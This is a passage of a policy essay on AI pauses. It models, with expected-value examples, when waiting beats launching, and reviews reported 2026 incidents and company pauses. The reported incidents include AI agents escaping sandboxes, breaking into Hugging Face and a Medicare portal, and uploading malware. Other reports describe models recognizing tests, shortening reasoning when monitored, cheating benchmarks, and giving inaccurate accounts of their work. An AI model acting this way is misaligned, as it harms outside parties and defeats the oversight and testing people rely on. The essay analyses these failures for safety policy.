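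### A small launch of a system that nobody can stop

Those conditions can be tried on the launch example. Suppose that waiting teaches the developers nothing, but that they can launch their system in a share x of its possible uses. If it is uncontrollable, they discover this with probability x, as in Gans's model, and hold back the rest. Assume for the moment that a partial launch risks only a proportional part of the loss. Its expected value is

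20x + (1 − x)(12 + 60x).

The value of a partial launch is highest, at about 31, when x is 57%. Launching everything now is worth 20, and waiting without learning is worth 12. For waiting to match the partial launch, tests made in the meantime would have to catch about a third of uncontrollable systems.

But an uncontrollable AI system may not do harm in proportion to the number of its users. If it can copy itself to other computers or break into them, a launch in one company could cause the whole loss of 300. The developers would still learn that it was uncontrollable, but too late to prevent anything. With this one change, the partial launch is worth

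0.8 × (90 + 10x) − 0.2 × 300 = 12 + 8x.

This rises steadily with x, so a small launch is never better than a full one, and learning contributes nothing to its value.

| What the developers do | Harm proportional to the launch | Any launch risks the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Launch in 57% of uses | 31 | 17 |
| Launch everywhere now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for tests that catch half of uncontrollable systems | 42 | 42 |

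In the second column, waiting is best whenever tests catch more than about 13% of uncontrollable systems, the same threshold as before. Gans's argument for learning by using therefore holds for harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs or misinformation, but mostly fails for loss of control.

The developers could instead try out a weaker system that couldn't do much harm even if it misbehaved. That limits the loss, but the results may not be very informative about a stronger system. For loss of control, the more closely a trial resembles the real launch, the more informative it is, but also the more dangerous. How far a trial can be both informative and safe is an empirical question that none of these models addresses.

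### Extinction, rivals and hidden harms

None of the models covers extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% probability of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to include lesser harms. But the damage in their model is at most five times a sector's output and affects only sectors that use the technology, half of which can go back to the old technology afterwards. So they combine a probability partly based on fears of extinction with a much milder disaster. They note that subtracting damage from output, as they do, may not suit existential risk, and they cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the decision to use AI that might cause extinction depends crucially on how averse people are to risk.

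In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, gradual adoption is attractive because people learn of the danger from a disaster in time to save everyone who has not yet adopted the technology, as well as those who can stop using it. If the disaster killed everyone, gradual adoption would save nobody, and the planner would have to rely on whatever warning came beforehand.

The models also mostly leave out competition. Acemoglu and Lensman and Gans both assume one planner for the whole economy. Tewari accounts for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting, and leaves how competitors would respond to each other for later work. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a single country, though they cite recent research by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects their regulators.

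How a rival affects the case for waiting depends on where the harm falls. If AI does most of its damage where people use it, a country that waits can learn from other countries' experience while avoiding most of the harm. But if every country waited for another to go first, none would learn this way.

If an uncontrollable system would harm everyone, waiting protects a country only if the others wait too. Suppose the developers in the launch example have perfect tests, and that if their system is uncontrollable, a rival will launch one just like it with probability r. Waiting is then worth 72 − 60r, which is better than launching now unless r is above about 0.87, because launching an uncontrollable system first would not make anyone safer. This assumes that the rival's system would be uncontrollable in exactly the same cases, and that the developers lose nothing else by coming second. Someone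 who thinks a rival would be more reckless, or that being first brings lasting power, will see much greater disadvantages in waiting.

A harm may not appear during a quiet period or a small trial. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting first-period harm differ at random from long-run harm, so a trial reduces uncertainty without removing it. In their model, a developer may have to withdraw a system even after a fairly good trial, because too much remains unknown. Gans instead assumes that harm always becomes known by the end of the second period.

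Acemoglu and Lensman's planner becomes more optimistic with every year that passes without a disaster. But the technology also improves every year, and we may learn little about strong systems from using weak ones. Suppose that half of the planner's initial 20% probability of disaster comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and that we cannot observe this risk until someone builds them. After 40 years without a disaster, the planner should still put the probability at about 12%, not 3%.

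The problem is worse if a system can recognize a trial, as it might recognize a practice shutdown, and behave well during it. The developers would then learn nothing from a clean result. If the same is true of laboratory tests, the detection rate is zero and the choice depends only on the probability that the system is uncontrollable. With the payoffs in the launch example, the developers should launch at once if that probability is below 0.25 and never launch if it is higher.

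## What have tests, incidents and research taught about control so far?

In the launch example, developers should wait for tests that catch more than about 13% of uncontrollable systems. Nobody has measured this detection rate, because nobody has knowingly built an uncontrollable system and tested it. The closest evidence is the record of lesser failures from 2025 and 2026, in which a model broke its instructions or escaped the computers meant to contain it. That record probably makes detection look better than it is, because it leaves out failures nobody has noticed.

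### A test that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

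OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Developers could not have learned this without running the models, but they learned it late, and from an accident during the test rather than from its results.

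In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and other agents reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The company already had monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved them with hindsight, so they would probably do worse against something new.

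The launch example assumes that testing is harmless. Suppose instead that an uncontrollable system escapes during the tests with probability e and causes the full loss of 300. Waiting is then worth 12 + 60 × s × (1 − e), so an escape has the same effect as a missed detection. If half of all uncontrollable systems escaped, the tests would have to catch about 27% of the others to justify the delay.

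### What tests find before release

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's safety team saw the model carry on with tasks without asking permission, use outside tools when that was unsafe, and give users inaccurate accounts of its work. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

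This is good evidence that tests can catch a model that oversteps its permissions while testers are watching. It is much weaker evidence that they can catch one that would do so only when nobody was checking. The fault may also return, since Mint reports that OpenAI had to trade off the model's persistence on hard tasks against the risk of unauthorized actions.

How well the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within bounds depended heavily on the test. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model with a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, simulated a situation in which a model could attack software suppliers that were out of bounds. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according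 to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Both tests measure whether a model stays within its permissions, yet Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's test and more than four times worse on the institute's. This may be because OpenAI had started training its next models against the behaviors behind the July incident, which would help most on a test that resembles the incident. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so its figures do not measure how often customers would see such behavior. Still, a developer who had run only OpenAI's test would have been reassured about Astra's safety.

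Four Anthropic models got into outside organizations' systems during security exercises that a faulty setup had connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never given its models an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises, which should help it spot this failure in later models.

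Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it has studied most closely. One that blocks dangerous actions would have stopped two and mostly failed on the third. Another, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, and the monitor treated this as true. New monitors designed to detect escapes reliably caught all of these behaviors, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

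### How long failures stay unnoticed

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the computers behind an Australian website that publishes Medicare statistics. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine and got around a restriction when the site refused it some information. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found that it read any patient's records. OpenAI was testing the agent and had not released it, but the agent acted on a live public service, so the case gives some idea of how long harm in the outside world can go unnoticed.

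OpenAI discovered the access on August 11, 54 days after the breach, and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted a review of older activity.

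Anthropic took even longer to discover one of its four incidents. It happened in January 2026, and a July search of about 141,000 records missed it. Staff came across it in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records, had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as bad as the four.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have ended before anyone knew about the January incident, and the 14-day period Anthropic planned to try would have ended before anyone knew about either case. Developers do not necessarily need seven months to find such things. The evidence was in the companies' own files, and it went undiscovered mostly because nobody had searched them thoroughly. When another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions on September 20, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes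 and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A good part of the improvement since June came from turning on existing tools, which required no pause.

Explaining a failure takes longer than noticing it. Wijk and colleagues had so many long records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's root causes could take weeks or months. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause.

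### Tests that a system can recognize

Tests are least likely to detect the systems they are meant to find, which are those that would resist their operators only when resistance could succeed. If such a system can tell that it is being tested, it behaves well, and the testers see what they would see from a safe system. A safe system, or one with an ordinary fault such as sloppy work, behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test.

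If tests catch 80% of the uncontrollable systems that conceal nothing, but none of those that recognize the test and behave well during it, the overall detection rate depends on what share of uncontrollable systems are of the second kind.

| Share of uncontrollable systems that conceal it | Detection rate s | Value of waiting | Chance that a system that passes is uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
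| 0 | 0.8 | 60 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 48 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 36 | 13% |
| 75% | 0.2 | 24 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 17 | 19% |

Waiting is worth more than launching now, which is worth 20, unless more than five in six uncontrollable systems conceal that they are uncontrollable. This assumes that tests catch 80% of the uncontrollable systems that don't conceal it, which is generous for new kinds of failure, given what Anthropic's audits missed, and less so for familiar ones. If the tests caught fewer, waiting would stop being the better choice at a lower rate of concealment. Even at 80%, if three quarters of uncontrollable systems conceal it, passing the tests lowers the risk that a system is uncontrollable only from 20% to 17%.

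Models have become better at recognizing tests. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This rate doesn't measure concealment, because a model can recognize a test and behave no differently. It may also miss cases where a model recognizes a test without showing it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt its incidents as simulations in which the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run by the newer models, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the setting was simulated. Such a test could overstate the danger if a model would hold back when real people might suffer.

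But the real incident involving Mythos 5 casts doubt on that defense. In its reasoning, the model called the internet a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make the evidence stronger and reran the model from that point. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company now regrets basing such strong claims on what the models had written.

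Developers still rely heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. A few weeks later, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to safety documentation quoted by Gizmodo. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

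OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But a lower rate of misbehavior in tests is harder to trust if the model's reasoning is also harder to read.

A METR investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later systems are better at concealing such behavior, a year without known incidents could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that they can no longer detect it.

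### Research on failures that people can already measure

Knowing that a system is dangerous only lets developers shelve it, while research may let them repair it. Suppose nobody runs any tests, but research during the delay makes half of all uncontrollable systems controllable. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 51. If tests instead catch half of the uncontrollable systems, waiting is worth 42, because shelved systems provide no benefit.

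The most encouraging result of 2026 comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten known failures, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and helping with harmful requests when the user disguises them. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could not copy good behavior from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

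Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, with methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On almost every failure, it also showed up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not see their scores and try again, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

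In another trial, a weaker Claude model had 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this kind of work keeps succeeding, a month of delay may achieve much more in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

Yet the method needs a benchmark to aim at, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have none because they are new or rare, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. In their study, deception means that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. That is a real fault, but it is quite different from a model behaving well because it has recognized a test. A benchmark for that second problem would have to work even on models that can tell they are being tested.

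The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these just resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and the researchers reported none of the 39 as results. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher model that pursues high scores more aggressively could manipulate the evaluation itself. They add that the worst failures may appear only in work lasting days. Experiments on such work are slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

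### Evidence that arrives after the model has changed

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come before they are ready for it. The dilemma gets worse as models change faster than researchers can study them.

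A randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work in biology tested models from the middle of 2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models. Careful trials take time because they need participants and a laboratory, and training a new model doesn't make these faster to arrange.

If a study takes eight months and developers release a stronger model every four, its results will describe a model two releases old. If developers released one every twelve months instead, the study would finish while its subject was still the newest model, and they could use the findings when building the next one. This is the best argument for a pause that stops capability from advancing but lets research continue. Researchers would learn at the same rate, but they would learn more about each generation of models before the next one arrived.

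Without a pause, the detection rate may not rise, because researchers improve their tests for one model and then the next is better at recognizing tests or harder to monitor, as Astra was. The value of a pause depends on how quickly the rate would rise if the models stopped changing. Suppose that each month of waiting reduces the value of a controllable system by 1, and that tests catch nothing at first. Suppose also that each month of research lets developers catch a fixed share of the uncontrollable systems they would still have missed.

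| Share of remaining misses that each month of research eliminates | Best length of wait | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none, launch now | 20 |
| 2% | 21 months | 24 |
| 5% | 26 months | 43 |
| 10% | 20 months | 57 |
| 20% | 13 months | 66 |

Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as it raises the detection rate by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The best wait is longest when research is moderately fast. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless, and if it is very fast, developers soon know enough. Lifland and Amodei want slowdowns of very different lengths, but they may both accept this reasoning and disagree about which row applies. The record of 2026 does not settle that question. Progress that year on failures that people can measure was probably faster than in any row. But nobody has shown progress on systems that conceal what they would do, and the loss of readable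 reasoning suggests that this problem has recently got worse.

Opponents of a pause reply that the important evidence comes from more capable systems. Amodei makes this argument about 2023, and the AI Security Institute's results support it. In its simulations, Sol attacked an out-of-bounds supplier in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. GPT-5.5 never did, though the institute ran fewer tests on it. Researchers with only GPT-5.5 to study would have seen no sign of this behavior. Some of what researchers hope to learn during a pause may therefore be impossible to learn from existing models.

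The reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because present models already misbehave in ways that nobody can fully explain. Researchers could use a long pause to find out why Mythos 5 misread its surroundings or how to keep a model's reasoning legible, and neither requires a stronger model. The reply also fits better with a pause in which developers build the next system but don't use it than with a halt to all training.

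Building the next system to study it brings back the risk that it escapes during tests. Suppose that lessons from today's models would let developers catch 30% of uncontrollable successors, while tests on a successor would catch 60%. Building and testing the successor is then the better way to learn, unless more than half of the uncontrollable ones would escape in the process.

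## Can a pause on AI be undone?

The developers in the launch example wait because they expect to launch later if the tests go well. Nearly all the value of waiting depends on that later launch, since a controllable system is worth nothing to them if they never launch it. For a pause to have this value, whoever orders it must be able to end it before a rival launches. The pause must also not make the eventual launch more dangerous, and the people in charge must act on what they have learned.

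### A pause that never ends

Let q now be the probability that a pause becomes permanent. A permanent ban is worth 0, the same as never launching, so with perfect tests waiting is worth 72(1 − q). Launching now is worth 20, so it is better only if q exceeds about 0.72. If the tests catch half of all uncontrollable systems, waiting is worth 42(1 − q) and the threshold falls to about 0.52.

These thresholds are high, so someone who thinks a pause has an even chance of becoming permanent can still favor it if the tests are that good. The risk of permanence matters only to people who would launch if the choice were now or never. For anyone who puts the chance of an uncontrollable system above 25%, even a permanent pause would be better than launching.

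Bostrom describes how people could extend a pause forever without anyone choosing a permanent ban. He compares them to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, they think "not today", and they think it again on the next date. This can also happen if the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, and so can wait a few decades. By then, a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons for delay.

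Bostrom expects competition to keep a pause from becoming permanent in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. MIRI's draft agreement would come close to creating such a body. Its council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a restart.

He also thinks a pause is less likely to last too long if officials impose it for technical reasons than if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. Public opinion in the United States would probably not push officials to lift a pause quickly. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. But many people who think AI is developing too fast may not want a permanent ban.

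### How earlier moratoria ended

Scientists and governments have paused risky research and technology before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

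The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999, several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing such products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The new rules took effect in 2004, and that May the European Commission formally ended the moratorium by approving a sweet corn for people to eat but not for farmers to grow. For years afterwards, European farmers grew almost no modified crops except one type of maize approved before the moratorium. Since 2015, more than half of the member states have used a new right to keep such crops out of their fields.

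In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The decision halted 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review new proposals case by case. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for this kind of work.

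The launch example gives some idea of how much value we could lose through delays this long. Suppose, as in the previous section, that each month of waiting reduces the value of a controllable system by 1.

| A pause as long as | Months | Value with perfect tests | Value if tests catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | 23 | 62 | 32 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | 38 | 50 | just under 20 |
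| EU crop approvals, 1998–2004 | 67 | 26 | 0 |

A pause that ends can still fail by lasting too long. Even the longest of these delays would be worthwhile if the tests were perfect. But if the tests catch half of uncontrollable systems, a delay of more than about three years would not be worthwhile, and after 67 months the system would no longer be worth launching.

All three moratoria ended once there was a procedure for approving particular cases, without anyone first having to prove that the whole field was safe. That is a reason to write the procedure for ending an AI pause before the pause begins. But these three cases probably make pauses look easier to end than they are, because people tend to remember a moratorium as a pause if it ended. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is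 still in force, and lifting it would take a three-quarters majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies ended their own 2026 pauses much faster. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

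The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

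In the launch example, an 11-day delay loses about 0.3 on average, so it is worthwhile if the work done in that time catches even one more uncontrollable system in 200. It is harder to tell whether the pause should have been longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A company that imposes its own pause also decides when the pause has achieved its purpose, so it may well resume too soon.

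In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, until January. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

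Anthropic had earlier made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. It pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay is consistent with that, since it is short and the company believes it is in a position to pause.

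### A rival who launches first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among American AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, though both would be better off if both cooperated.

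Suppose that a rival launches during the pause with probability r, and that the rival is more reckless than the developers in the example. Its system is uncontrollable with probability 0.4, so its launch has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. Waiting with perfect tests is then worth

72(1 − r) − 60r = 72 − 132r,

which exceeds 20 only while r is below about 0.39. An earlier version of the example, with a rival whose system was uncontrollable in exactly the same cases as the developers' own, gave a threshold of about 0.87. If the tests catch half of all uncontrollable systems, the threshold for the reckless rival is only about 0.22.

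This calculation assumes that launching first stops the rival. That may be true if the first superintelligence can prevent others, or if the rival would adopt a system that already works. But suppose the rival is equally likely to launch whatever the developers do, and that its system, if uncontrollable, ruins whatever the developers' system has achieved. Launching now is then worth 20 − 128r, and waiting is better for every value of r. Someone who argues for launching before a reckless rival has to explain how launching first would stop it.

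Warning of a rival's launch also strengthens the case for waiting. If the developers could launch just in time to stop the rival, they would get 12, the value of an untested late launch, instead of −60. Waiting would then be better until r reached about 0.87. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on something like this when it argues that the United States could slow down alone and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

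How long that would give it depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion from estimates of computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They cannot distill models that have not been built or released, so a pause would slow them down too.

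Nobody has tested these estimates against a real American halt, and the ChinaTalk article gives reasons they could be wrong in either direction. Chinese companies learn from research papers, stolen secrets and cheaper training data as well as from distillation, so losing American progress might hurt them more than the estimate implies. But attackers may find ways around the new defenses against distillation. Even a year would be too short for the slowdowns some advocates want. The AI Futures Project says that an international agreement could provide years or potentially decades of extra time, but that the United States would gain at most a year or so by acting alone.

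A single company's nearest rivals are in its own country. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay on a partisan site, quotes him as calling his six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Those releases show that a rival will not stop just because one company does, though they are not launches in the sense used here, because Google can still withdraw the models.

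### Computing power that piles up

A pause could also make the eventual launch riskier. Bostrom describes a pause on new systems during which companies go on building chips and improving algorithms. When it ends, developers can use all of this at once, so capabilities may rise much faster than they would have without the pause. People will also have had less time to learn from weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, which no government could control.

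The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder". It thinks the danger from it is greater under international agreements, because they can last longer and leave more computing power unused. Its plan for a ten-year delay therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a scheme meant to keep anyone from benefiting from the unused chips if the agreement collapses.

A pause might raise the chance that the next system is uncontrollable, which is 20% without one. If tests catch half of uncontrollable systems, waiting is better than launching now only if that chance stays below about 29%. The table compares this threshold with the ones for permanence and for a reckless rival, taking each problem separately.

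| Detection rate | Launch now if the chance of a permanent pause exceeds | Launch now if the chance of a reckless rival launching exceeds | Launch now if the chance that the system is uncontrollable rises above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 22% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 8% | 22% |

An abrupt restart hardly matters if the tests are perfect, because they would stop the additional dangerous systems. But if the tests are poor, a small increase in danger is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. The case of poor tests seems to me the most worrying for a long pause, since a sudden jump in capability might also make the tests worse.

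The jump in capability after a pause might be modest. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed, so doubling the stock of chips would bring much less than twice the progress. Better algorithms could still add to the jump. A government could also end a pause gradually, releasing a little computing power at a time and testing after each step, but not if the pause ended because another country withdrew.

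The form of the pause affects how much builds up. In the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, the government would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. This would prevent frontier training while letting companies keep earning money, but the chips would still be there afterwards. The group warns that companies might also generate training data in advance and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

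### People who do not act on what they learn

The launch example assumes that developers shelve a system that fails its tests. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision makers are willing and able to let the results affect deployment. If the tests are perfect but developers ignore a failure with probability w, the effect is the same as if the tests missed that share of uncontrollable systems, so waiting is worth 12 + 60(1 − w). Waiting is still better than launching now unless developers would ignore more than about 87% of failures. If the tests caught only half of uncontrollable systems, the limit would be about 73%. If developers instead ignore good results, they never launch and the pause becomes permanent.

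The record is mixed. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert in June 2026, but the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

People may be least able to act when it matters most, a difficulty that averages may hide. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this point about a different choice. Some people argue that humanity should make sure it survives because later generations can decide to stop if the future turns out badly. The post replies that in the worst futures, nobody is likely to have both the power and the motivation to stop. One commenter adds that the argument works best when the person making it is the one whose options stay open, since humanity as a whole might choose differently.

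Something similar could be true of a pause on AI. The people who order it may not be the ones who decide how to end it. Governments may change, and a government that fears losing a war may launch a system that has failed its tests. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to Amodei's plan for similar reasons. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it.

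Outside oversight might help. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by December 31, 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But their accord with the White House is voluntary, so an auditor who found a danger could not force a company to stop.

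### Badly made pauses

Bostrom lists many more ways a pause could backfire than the four failures above, and some of them would make it harder to pause again. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would do more good. If nobody heeds a call for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who made it may lose credibility. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks that slowing down early sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to do it well. OpenAI's second pause came only weeks after its first, which suggests that one pause need not deter a company from another, but it is little evidence of how voters would react.

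Other problems come from how a government would carry out a pause. Badly written rules could reduce safety work to filling in forms. A national security exemption could push AI development into the military, where there is less public scrutiny and possibly less competent alignment work. To enforce the pause, a state might build a powerful system of control and keep it afterwards. A pause could also cause a recession, or prolong the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced systems might have helped reduce. Bostrom also mentions radicalized supporters and companies that unite to play down the risks. He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and he accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research.

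He compares three kinds of pause. The ones that are hardest for a rival to undercut also tend to be the hardest to end.

| Who pauses | How easily it becomes permanent | How easily a rival launches first |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | Hardly at all, since it ends when a competitor catches up | Easily, once the lead is gone |
| One government, for its own companies | More easily, especially after a mass movement against AI | Still possible from abroad |
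| Many governments, by treaty | Most easily, since work could continue nowhere | Only by cheating or by staying out |

Bostrom finds a pause by the frontrunner relatively attractive because it is self-limiting, but he says that present leads are only a few months and that nobody can be sure who is ahead. He also suggests that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were close, they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest computing centers were idle.

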